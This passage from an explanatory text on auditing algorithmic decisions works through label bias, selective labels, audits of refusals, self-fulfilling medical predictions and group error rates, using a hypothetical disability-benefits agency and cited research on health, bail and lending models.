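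Before publication, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. After the study appeared, New York regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Another supplier, Milliman, reported no indication of racial bias in two of its Medicare models, but it did the testing itself. After working with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported biased algorithms throughout the American health-care system in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*.

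### How a label parts from its target

Cost was a poor measure of sickness, but a label can also mislead because of the decision's own effects. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of error.

| Source | What goes wrong | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | Every past refusal counts as proof that the claimant was not entitled |
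| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A refused claimant goes back to work in pain because she has no income |
| Selective labels | The decision determines whose outcome anyone observes | The agency checks the people it pays but not the people it refuses |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the outcome data misrepresent the rest | Caseworkers seldom granted claims for chronic pain, so few such claims appear among the checked grants |
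| Confounding | Something missing from the record influenced both the decision and the outcome | A caseworker heard on the telephone how ill a claimant was, and granted the claim |

Measurement error can affect any label. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the other four matter only where the decision affects what happens afterwards. This is a reason to choose a label that describes the case as it stood on the day of the decision. A claimant's income a year later depends on what the agency decided, but her entitlement on that day does not. The agency could obtain such a label from a *random audit*, in which assessors fully re-decide randomly chosen cases without seeing the network's answer. The label's main weakness would then be the assessors' own mistakes.

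### Testing the label

Engineers test a model by comparing its predictions with labels they held back during training. They cannot test the labels themselves this way, because nobody has the true values to compare them with. Guerdan and colleagues recommend combining several weaker kinds of evidence instead.

The simplest test is reliability. If two assessors often disagree about the same file, the label partly depends on who assessed it. Another test, outcome cross-validation, involves training a model on one label and checking how well it predicts others that experts consider related to the target, such as appeal results or later medical reviews. This test has limits. In the hospital study, all three models predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well. The agency should therefore also compare labels within groups A and B, and within types of disability. This need not take much data.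 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that 1,024 patients were enough for its method to identify the least biased of the same three labels.

The "Oracle Test", which requires no data, is to consider what would still be worrying if the model predicted its label perfectly. A network that perfectly predicted caseworkers' decisions would still repeat their 8,000 errors a year.

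A sensitivity analysis estimates how wrong the label could be before the conclusion changes. Suppose 3,000 of the agency's 30,000 refusals are wrong, and the assessors catch all of them but also mistakenly overturn 5 per cent of the 27,000 correct ones. They would report 4,350 wrongful refusals, or 14.5 per cent of all refusals, when the true rate is 10 per cent. An agency that didn't know how often its assessors made this mistake might withdraw a network that was no worse than its caseworkers.

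A biased label also affects which inputs the network should have. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to examine this. An extra input may make decisions worse, although developers usually assume that more information can only help. For example, if one regional office has always refused more readily than the others, an office code will help the network predict past decisions while revealing little about entitlement. Removing the code might worsen the network's results in the supplier's tests but improve its decisions.

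### The record of each case

Obermeyer and colleagues could do their study because the scores still existed years later and the hospital could link them to later health records. The benefits agency needs the same link, so each case needs an identifier that connects the following fields.

| Field | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs exactly as the network received them, with the original documents | Rerunning the case, or telling a bad decision from a bad conversion of the form |
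| Version of the model and, for a language model, the prompt and settings | Tracing a rise in errors to an update |
| Score | Comparing people with equal scores, or working out what another threshold would have done |
| Threshold in force that day | Telling a change in the claims from a change in policy |
| The system's output | Separating what the network proposed from what the agency decided |
| What the official did, and when | Finding out whether caseworkers correct errors, add their own or sign without reading |
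| Reasons given to the claimant | Checking whether the letter matched the evidence, or answering it on appeal |
| Later events, with dates and the reason for any check | Counting errors, or telling a random check from one that a suspicion prompted |

The agency should save these fields when it makes the decision. If it saves only a link to the claimant's current file, a later correction to her work history will overwrite the data the network used. The agency should also save the output, because a language model can produce a different one when rerun on the same prompt. The contract should require the supplier to keep old versions in working order.

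The official's action is worth recording even when the final decision is already on file, because the decision alone does not show whether the official used the system's recommendation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending job programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored it. If nobody had recorded this, a disappointing result could have looked like evidence that the recommendations were bad.

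The agency also has to decide whether to ask claimants which groups they belong to or to estimate this later from other data, which it would then have to keep. Asking is better where the law allows it, and it is best done on the application form, because people who have been turned away may never reply. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023) recommends recording detailed categories that people choose for themselves, because broad ones can hide differences within them. The agency can keep the answers in a separate file that neither the network nor the caseworkers can access.

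The agency should keep records long enough to compare them with evidence that arrives late, since some illnesses take years to diagnose. If it wants to see how claimants are doing five years after a decision, and runs that comparison once a year, it needs to keep the records for at least six years, even if the legal minimum is shorter. It should keep records of refusals as long as records of grants, because if it deletes them early it can never establish *x*, the number of wrongful refusals. An office may otherwise see little reason to store the files of people it doesn't pay. Keeping medical details this long raises a real privacy objection, which storing names separately from the other data only partly addresses.

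### Measuring the old process first

The agency can compare the network with its caseworkers only because it measured the caseworkers' errors before replacing them. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model, which is usually a mixture of rules, priority categories and discretion.

A supplier's figures cannot replace this baseline, because the supplier measured its product on different people in a different setting. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

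Comparing results before and after launch can mislead too. After New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment for defendants, pretrial detention fell by 67 per cent. Liu and colleagues point out that such tools often arrive with wider reforms, which makes it hard to tell how much the tool contributed. To separate the network's effect from other changes, the agency could for a while assign incoming claims at random to the caseworkers or to the network, so that both decide similar claims under the same rules. The same assessors should re-decide samples from each. If they overturn refusals too readily, they will inflate both error counts, but this will distort the comparison less than it distorts either count.

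### Limits written before the results

Suppose the agency launches without setting limits, and an audit later puts *x* at 4,000. The manager who bought the network could cite the lower total number of errors, while a claimants' group could cite the extra wrongful refusals. Each side would be choosing its measure after seeing which one supported its case.

The agency can prevent this by deciding in advance how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant. Let *w* be the number of wrongful grants that it considers as bad as one wrongful refusal. With 3,500 wrongful grants, the network does more harm than the caseworkers did if

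*wx* + 3,500 > 3,000*w* + 5,000, or *x* > 3,000 + 1,500/*w*

The limit is 4,500 wrongful refusals if the two errors are equally bad, 3,750 if *w* is 2, and 3,300 if *w* is 5. The value of *w* is a judgement about what a disabled person loses when the agency wrongly refuses her. Statisticians cannot supply that judgement, so ministers or senior officials should make it openly.

A limit on wrongful refusals is safer as a number per 100,000 claims than as a percentage of refusals, because a network that refuses more people can meet a percentage limit while making more wrongful refusals. Caseworkers now wrongly refuse 3,000 people, which is 10 per cent of all refusals. A network that refused 40,000 people, 3,900 of them wrongly, would meet a 10 per cent limit while wrongly refusing 900 more people than the caseworkers did. An audit gives only an estimate, so the rule also has to state whether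 the agency will act on the best estimate or wait until chance is an unlikely explanation for a result above the limit. Waiting protects the supplier from bad luck, but if the errors are real, more claimants will be wrongly refused in the meantime.

### A monitoring plan for the benefits agency

Before launch, the agency could have adopted a plan that set *w* at 2, which gives the caseworkers' errors a weighted total of 2 × 3,000 + 5,000 = 11,000.

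| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether the claimant met the legal conditions on the day of the decision, as a full examination would establish |
| Label | The finding of two assessors who work separately, can request more evidence and do not see the network's answer. A third settles disagreements |
| Label test | Before launch, measure how often assessors disagree and compare their findings with appeal results, by group and type of disability |
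| Baseline | Per 100,000 claims, caseworkers wrongly refused 3,000 and wrongly granted 5,000 |
| Case record | Save all eight fields for every claim at the time of the decision, and add later events as they occur |
| Groups | Ask claimants on a separate form, and report results for groups A and B separately |
| Audit | Every quarter, draw refusals and grants at random and have the assessors re-decide them |
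| Investigate | If the best estimate exceeds 3,000 wrongful refusals per 100,000 claims |
| Stop | If wrongful refusals, counted twice, plus wrongful grants exceed 11,000 per 100,000 claims on the best estimate. The network then proposes no more refusals, and caseworkers decide |
| Retention | Keep grants and refusals for six years, or until any appeal ends if that is later |
| Responsibility | The head of audit, who had no part in buying the network, runs the plan and can order the stop |
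| Changes | Publish each change with its date and reason, and apply it only to later decisions |

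## Measuring errors when the true outcome is hidden or changed by the decision

Under the monitoring plan, assessors re-decide a sample of refusals because the agency's ordinary records will never show how many refusals were wrong. This problem, called *selective labels*, also affects courts and banks. A judge learns whether a defendant will return to court only if she releases him before trial, and a bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it lends to him.

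*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem to 1983 work in medical statistics on verification bias, which arises when only selected patients go on to have the definitive examination that would show whether a diagnostic test was right. Sometimes the favourable decision hides the outcome. For example, when a child-protection hotline worker decides that a call needs no investigation, nobody may find out whether the child was in danger.

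*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes in passing that a label may exist for everyone but stay hidden from the decision-maker, or may come into being only after a favourable decision. An assessor can still find out whether the woman with the back injury met the legal conditions on the day, but no investigation can establish whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The agency is therefore better placed than a court to measure its errors, provided it pays for the investigation.

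### Accuracy on approved cases

The agency found 3,500 errors among its 70,000 grants, so it could truthfully report that 95 per cent of the decisions it checked were correct. Over all 100,000 decisions, the figure would be 96.5 per cent if every refusal was right and 66.5 per cent if every refusal was wrong. Checking the grants more thoroughly would not narrow this range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) states mathematically that, as data accumulates, the error rate on labelled cases approaches the rate among people who received a favourable decision, which may differ from the rate for everyone.

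The difference can be large when officials know things that are not in the data. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have no credit history and otherwise identical records. A loan officer telephones their employers and approves the 100 who seem most secure, and 5 of them default. Of the other 900, 270 would have defaulted. A network trained on the bank's past loans will predict a 5 per cent default rate for such applicants, and this will appear accurate when tested on other past loans, because those borrowers passed the same telephone check. If the bank then relies on the prediction and lends to all 1,000, 275 will default.

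Retraining on the newest data may not correct such a mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an artificial example in which every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only one type of applicant, a tenth of the total. Everyone it accepts repays, so its own data never reveal that it is wrong about the rest. The model is so simple that raising the predicted chance of repayment for one type lowers it for the other. Each retraining therefore pushes the model towards the most extreme setting available, which gives the other nine-tenths their highest predicted chance of default.

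### Bounds and the assumptions that narrow them

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the people the agency refused. The number of wrongful refusals, *x*, then lies between 0 and 30,000, and the false positive rate lies between 0 and 31 per cent (30,000 of 96,500). Nobody can reasonably dispute this range, but the head of audit cannot use it to decide whether to investigate, which is required above 3,000 wrongful refusals, or whether to stop the network, which is required above 3,750 when there are 3,500 wrongful grants.

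Plausible assumptions may barely narrow the range of possible error rates. For example, it seems safe to assume that refused claimants are no more likely to be entitled than those who received grants, of whom 95 per cent were entitled. This assumption lowers the maximum for *x* to 28,500 and the maximum false positive rate to 30 per cent.

The agency can get an exact answer if it makes a much stronger assumption, that among people with the same record, those it refused are just as likely to be entitled as those it paid. Statisticians call such labels *missing at random*. The agency could then look at similar people who received grants to estimate how many refused claimants were entitled. This also requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of claimant has some chance of a grant.

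The agency will struggle to satisfy both conditions. If the network alone decided, refusals would depend only on the record, so the labels would be missing at random. But nobody with a score of 0.71 would receive a grant, so the agency would have no one to compare with the woman with the back injury. Caseworkers who override the network create some overlap, but they probably do so because of something missing from the record, in which case the labels are no longer missing at random.

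Where overlap fails, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests assuming that experts are right about the kinds of case they almost always decide the same way. The researchers tried this on records from Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. They recorded a call as needing no investigation if workers would investigate fewer than one in twenty calls of that kind. This made little difference to measured performance, because few calls were so clear-cut. In a partly artificial version of the data with many such calls, a model trained only on investigated cases did very badly over part of its range, but this showed up only when the test included the assumed labels.

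De-Arteaga and colleagues leave for later work the case where experts agree because they share a bias. This is the case that matters for the benefits agency, because if its caseworkers nearly always refused claims for chronic pain, the method would record all those refusals as correct.

Some 2026 research is about what a regulator can conclude without knowing the exact error rate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) consider whether another algorithm could be more accurate for each of two groups without widening the gap between their rates of favourable decisions. Sometimes they can show that one exists without assuming anything about how the labels went missing, because they can construct a single replacement that does better whatever the hidden outcomes are. A regulator may therefore be able to establish that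 a better system exists even when the bounds on the current system's error rate are too wide to show how often it errs. For exact results, they also need labels missing at random and overlap, and their draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that selective labels can also make the relation between inputs and outcomes seem to have shifted. If the agency moved its threshold and compared checked grants from before and after, it might conclude that its claimants had changed when only the selection had.

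### Lenient and strict deciders

If cases are assigned to officials at random, the outcomes of cases that a lenient official approves provide information about people a stricter official would have refused. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used this to develop a procedure called *contraction* and tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

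Suppose that before adopting the network, the agency assigned claims at random, 1,000 to each caseworker. A lenient caseworker granted 800, of which 60 were wrong, and a strict one granted 700, of which 40 were wrong. To test the network, an analyst takes the lenient caseworker's 800 grants and has the network refuse the 100 with the highest scores. If 35 of those 100 grants were wrong, 25 wrong grants remain among 700, compared with the strict caseworker's 40 at the same refusal rate.

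This comparison also covers wrongful refusals, although nobody has observed any. Chance gave both caseworkers about the same number of entitled claimants. The network working on top of the lenient caseworker grants 675 of them and the strict caseworker grants 660, so the strict caseworker wrongly refuses 15 more, whatever the total is. (With only 1,000 claims each, luck could produce a difference of this size, so a real test would need many caseworkers.)

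Contraction gives no information about outcomes for the 200 people whom even the lenient caseworker refused, so it cannot test a more generous threshold than hers. It also requires decision-makers who differ in leniency. Once a single network applies a threshold of 0.60 to every claim, only overrides produce such differences, so the agency should run this test on its old records before launch.

The best-known application is to bail in New York City, where chance largely determines which judge a defendant meets. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an algorithm could cut crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Contraction alone could not have produced these simulated results, because both policies release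 some defendants whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to use the behaviour of released defendants with similar records to estimate how those defendants would have behaved.

The judges may not have been making mistakes, because they might have cared about something other than court appearances or noticed things in the courtroom that were not in the data. A re-analysis of the New York data by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) allows for both possibilities, using a method developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method tests whether any consistent set of preferences, combined with accurate predictions, could explain a judge's decisions. Rambachan's own study of 758,027 decisions found that at least 32 per cent of the city's judges made decisions that could not be explained this way, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is good evidence that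 many judges mispredict, but it does not show that a particular algorithm would do better in practice.

Getting from a comparison to an actual error rate takes a further assumption. In the benefits example, the lenient caseworker granted 100 more claims than the strict one, and 80 of the extra claimants were entitled. If those 100 claims were typical of all claims, 800 of every 1,000 claimants would be entitled, and 60 of the lenient caseworker's 200 refusals would be wrong. Chen and colleagues give the general formula for the share entitled among people with record *X*:

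Cov(*DY*, *Z* | *X*) / Cov(*D*, *Z* | *X*)

Here *D* is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal, *Y* is 1 if the claimant was entitled, *Z* identifies the caseworker, and Cov means covariance. They prove that the formula is right only if the difference a caseworker makes to a decision is unrelated to hidden facts about entitlement. That condition is hard to believe, because caseworkers disagree most about borderline claims, which are not typical. Chen and colleagues consider such conditions too strong and derive bounds that apply when the conditions fail.

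A change in the law can also make hidden outcomes visible. In April 2019, New York legislators required judges to release defendants in almost all misdemeanour and nonviolent felony cases, though they later reversed parts of the law. According to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, published by the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, the researchers behind the city's release tool then had to check whether its predictions still held. Such a law also lets researchers see how people whom judges would once have jailed behave after release, although other things may change at the same time.

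### Approving a few people at random

A lender can obtain the missing evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approves 1 per cent of them, each represents 100 such applicants, and their repayments show roughly how many of the others would have repaid. The lender has to offer them the same terms as other borrowers, because a higher interest rate could itself cause defaults.

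*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses when a decision-maker should accept people in order to learn their outcomes, in a simplified setting where it cannot tell applicants apart. If the decision-maker values present gains above future ones, the best policy is to accept people until the results are bad enough and then stop, although it then no longer receives the evidence that might show that stopping was a mistake. If it cares about the average result over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of acceptance.

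The benefits agency does not need to approve claims at random, because paying a claimant would not reveal whether she was entitled to the money. Someone would still have to examine her case, and they can do that without paying her first.

### Auditing 600 refusals

The agency draws 600 of the year's 30,000 refusals by lot, and its assessors fully re-decide them. They find that 72 of the claimants were entitled. The estimated false discovery rate is 72/600, or 12 per cent. The margin of error comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

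1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 600) ≈ 0.026

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 9.4 to 14.6 per cent. Across all 30,000 refusals, that is about 3,600 wrongful refusals, with a range of 2,820 to 4,380. The false positive rate is about 5.1 per cent (3,600 of 70,100). With 600 files, the agency has narrowed the range for this rate from 0–31 per cent to about 4–6 per cent.

Under the monitoring plan, 3,600 wrongful refusals require an investigation but not a stop. The plan counts each wrongful refusal twice, so adding the 3,500 wrongful grants gives a total of 10,700, just under the limit of 11,000. The network makes about 7,100 errors in all, compared with the caseworkers' 8,000, but it wrongly refuses about 600 more people than they did. The interval for wrongful refusals includes both 3,000 and 3,750, so chance could have put the estimate on either side of either limit. Halving the margin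 of error would take an audit of about four times as many files, and distinguishing 3,600 from 3,750 would take more than 10,000 files.

The agency now has to pay the 72 claimants. It also knows that about 3,500 other people are probably in the same position, but it doesn't know who they are.

The calculation assumes that every refusal had the same chance of selection and that the assessors reached a decision on every file. Appeals do not meet the first condition, because claimants choose whether to appeal. The second may fail if people have moved, died or stopped answering letters. Suppose the assessors could not re-decide 60 of the 600 files and found the 72 errors among the other 540. The share of wrongful refusals in the sample could then be anywhere from 12 to 22 per cent, depending on the missing 60. The agency would do better to spend money on tracing those people than on drawing more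 files. (Splitting the audit between groups A and B raises its own problems, since each group then has fewer files.)

### When the auditors are wrong

Assessors can miss an entitled claimant or overturn a correct refusal. If they recognise a share *s* of the wrongful refusals and mistakenly overturn a share *f* of the correct ones, then an audit that finds 12 per cent implies a true share of

(0.12 − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

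| Wrongful refusals the assessors recognise (*s*) | Correct refusals they overturn (*f*) | True share of refusals that are wrong | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 12% | 3,600 |
| 100% | 5% | 7.4% | 2,210 |
| 80% | 0% | 15% | 4,500 |
| 80% | 5% | 9.3% | 2,800 |

The same 72 findings could mean that the network makes fewer errors of both kinds than the caseworkers did, or that it makes as many errors in total and should stop proposing refusals. These ranges do not account for chance variation, and auditing more files would not narrow them.

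To estimate *s* and *f*, the agency can include files that a more thorough examination, such as a home visit and a new medical report, has already settled. These files must be as hard as ordinary ones, or the assessors will seem more reliable than they are. The assessors should not know which files the agency refused, so the pile should also contain grants. Comparing two assessors reveals carelessness but not a shared misreading of the law, since two people who both apply a condition too strictly will agree.

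Expert opinion is the nearest equivalent of an audit for outcomes that never happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of patients' neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It evaluates predictions in the usual way when the outcome is certain, and against experts' guesses about what would have happened when it is not. This is reasonable, but nobody can check those guesses the way the agency can check an assessor.

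### Predictions that change what they predict

A decision can also change the outcome. Suppose a hospital alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without early treatment. Doctors treat them all, and only 10 deteriorate. The records show 90 false alarms, although the alert helped 30 of those patients. The predictions for those 30 were *self-defeating*, meaning that they look wrong because people acted on them successfully.

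A *self-fulfilling* prediction looks right because people acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. A hospital might decide not to offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. These might include people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival might then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO, and the hospital would not notice if better technology had made the treatment worthwhile for them.

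A prediction can cause problems even when it does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who was predicted to die and would have died anyway, the prediction was right. But the record looks the same as that of a patient who would have lived with continued treatment, so doctors cannot use it to tell the two cases apart.

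van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its measured performance improves. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit and continues to treat those who do not.

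In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. Model performance is commonly measured by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the 20 additional deaths are all in the group the model ranks lower.

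Whether a change in the AUC is good news depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now, as van Amsterdam and colleagues work out:

| Treatment before the model | Whom doctors treat now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
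| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds only when the model adds one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations, the harmful cases arose without extreme treatment effects. The paper recommends the table for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, not as a substitute for a proper trial.

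Another common check is for *calibration*, which means, for example, that 40 per cent of the patients with a predicted survival of 40 per cent do survive. The radiotherapy model would fail this check after launch, since only 20 per cent of the fast group now survive, but a model that saved lives would fail too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after launch only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only for patients to whom the treatment makes no difference. A hospital that requires its model to stay calibrated therefore rules out any model that improves outcomes by changing treatment.

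Discarding outcomes that earlier decisions influenced is a partial remedy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving them less weight and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Those patients are valuable evidence, but doctors may have treated them because they looked stronger than expected from their records.

The benefits agency avoids most of this problem because its target is entitlement on the day of the decision, which a refusal cannot change. The problem could still arise through the inputs if the network treats an earlier refusal as evidence against a claimant, because one wrong refusal would then make another more likely.

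### Randomised and staggered introduction

To learn whether a model improves people's lives, an organisation has to compare similar people who went through the process with and without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a *cluster randomised trial*, in which chance determines which doctors have access to the model. Randomising whole clinics or offices instead of individual patients keeps staff from applying what they learned from the model to people in the comparison group. Any difference in average outcomes beyond what chance would produce is then an effect of introducing the model.

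Such a trial measures the combined effect of the model and everything introduced with it. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial of data-driven student advising at Georgia State University, which raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. This is strong evidence for the programme, but the trial alone cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the advisers. An observational study of a Wisconsin system that warned schools about students who might drop out suggested a weak effect or none. Because the programmes differed, these results don't show that prediction works in universities but fails in schools.

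An agency that intends to use the network everywhere can introduce it in stages. If it has 20 offices, it could add five each quarter in random order. Until the last group joins, it can compare offices that have the network with those still waiting, which separates the network's effect from that of a recession or a new benefit rule that affects them all. It can follow claimants from both groups for years, though the comparison weakens as refused claimants reapply under the new system. Claims within an office tend to be similar, so 20 offices deciding 5,000 claims each provide much less information than 100,000 claims randomised individually.

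The agency needs the audit as well as a trial. A trial can show that claimants in offices using the network ended up poorer or sicker, but not which claimants should have received a grant. Two offices whose claimants have the same average income might still differ in how many people they wrongly refused.

### The ethics of approving and refusing by lot

Random approval can do harm even though it gives people what they asked for. A borrower who cannot repay may be worse off than if the bank had refused her, and a defendant released at random may hurt someone who never agreed to the experiment. A court could limit random release to defendants accused of minor offences, and a bank could limit random approval to small loans for applicants near the approval threshold. They would then learn nothing about the people they left out, whom they may be most wrong about. Restricting the experiment in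 this way is usually still worthwhile where a wrong approval could injure someone.

People may also object to a lottery because it can give different answers to two applicants with the same record. Chance already affects defendants, who may get a strict judge or a lenient one, and that assignment isn't designed to reduce later mistakes. An open lottery with a small, fixed share of approvals seems easier to defend, as long as the organisation uses the results.

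Random refusal is much harder to justify. The agency would deny a disabled woman money it believes she is legally owed, to learn what happens to people without it. Medical trials withhold treatment when doctors do not know whether it works and patients have agreed to take part, but the agency has no such doubt about what it owes her. It would also learn little about its errors, because it can already check the people it pays. A court that jailed defendants at random would do even greater harm and would not learn how they would have behaved if released.

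The exception is real scarcity. If a hospital has 100 places in a care programme and 300 equally suitable patients, it must turn away 200 whatever method it uses to choose. A lottery then denies no one a place that a fair rule would have guaranteed them, and the hospital can compare the outcomes of patients who got a place with those of patients who did not.

Child protection is difficult in a different way, because the county gets its evidence by investigating families, which is itself intrusive. To find out how many dangerous cases its hotline misses, a county would have to investigate some families it has no good reason to suspect. A visit from an investigator is much less serious than losing a benefit or going to jail, but it can frighten a family and leave a record. The county could start with a fuller review of the information it already holds on a random sample of calls and send investigators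 only where that review raises a concern, but it would then miss dangers that don't appear in its files.

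## Comparing error rates between groups of people

The agency's assessors found 72 wrongful refusals in 600 files, or 12 per cent. Group A makes 80 per cent of the claims, so the error rate in group B could be far higher without changing this average much. Because the agency asked claimants for their group on a separate form, it can count decisions and errors for each group.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

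Comparing the decisions that different groups receive does not require an audit. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, and its *selection-rate ratio* is that rate divided by the rate for the most favoured group. The agency grants 72 per cent of group A's claims and 62 per cent of group B's, so group B's ratio is 0.86.

In 1978, American regulators adopted a test for employers based on this ratio. Under the *four-fifths rule*, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), meaning that a hiring procedure disproportionately excludes people of one race, sex or ethnic group. A smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers of people.

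The four-fifths rule is meant for employers, but a benefits agency that refused 28 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of another would pass it. The rule compares rates of favourable decisions, which here are 72 and 62 per cent, a ratio of 0.86. Comparing the refusal rates instead gives 0.74, which would fail. The rule is also stricter about small differences when favourable decisions are rare. An employer that hires 2 per cent of one group and 1.5 per cent of another fails with a ratio of 0.75, while one that hires 90 and 73 per cent passes with 0.81.

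Like any count of decisions, the ratio also does not show who was entitled, so the agency could raise it to 1 by refusing 8,000 more entitled people in group A. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law, warned employers that satisfying the rule might not be enough to show that an AI tool was lawful, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*.

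The rule's future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing it conflict with the statute they interpret. National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) also reports that the EEOC has already stopped enforcing claims based on disparate effects. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). The statute would not change, and rejected applicants could still sue under it. People will probably keep using the ratio even after the withdrawal, if only because it is easy to calculate.

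### Wrongful refusals in each group

Of the 600 refusals in the audit, 448 came from group A and 152 from group B. The assessors overturned 45 of group A's, or 10.0 per cent, and 27 of group B's, or 17.8 per cent. These are false discovery rates, and they differ by 7.7 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.100 × 0.900 / 448 + 0.178 × 0.822 / 152) ≈ 0.067

so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 14 points. The agency can be fairly confident that refusals in group B are wrong more often, but it can't tell whether the gap is minor or enormous. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, because it supplied only 152 files.

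To narrow the margin to 4 points either way, the agency would need about

(1.96 / 0.04)² × (0.100 × 0.900 + 0.178 × 0.822) ≈ 568

audited refusals in each group. It should draw the two samples separately. If it drew from all refusals together, it would have to audit about 2,240 files before 568 of them came from group B, instead of 1,136. Even without a bigger budget, splitting the present 600 files equally would cut the margin on the gap from 6.7 to 5.5 points, while the margin on the overall rate would grow only from 2.6 to 2.8.

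If the agency samples each group separately, it should weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all refusals when it calculates the overall rate. With 568 files from each group and the same error rates as before, this gives 12 per cent. A plain average would give 13.9 per cent, which implies about 4,170 wrongful refusals a year and would require the agency to stop the network under the monitoring plan. The agency should also decide beforehand which groups it will compare. If it makes twenty comparisons where no real difference exists, it should expect about one of them to look significant by chance.

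The false discovery rate covers only people whom the agency refused. An entitled claimant awaiting a decision would care more about the false positive rate, the chance that the agency will refuse an entitled person. That rate depends on how many people in each group were entitled, and therefore also on the errors among grants. The table assumes that 5 per cent of grants are wrong in each group, the same as the overall rate.

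| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Refusals | 22,400 | 7,600 |
| Wrongful refusals, estimated from the audit | 2,250 | 1,350 |
| Wrongful grants, at 5% of grants | 2,880 | 620 |
| Entitled claimants | 56,970 | 13,130 |
| Selection rate | 72% | 62% |
| False discovery rate | 10.0% | 17.8% |
| False positive rate | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| False negative rate | 12.5% | 9.0% |

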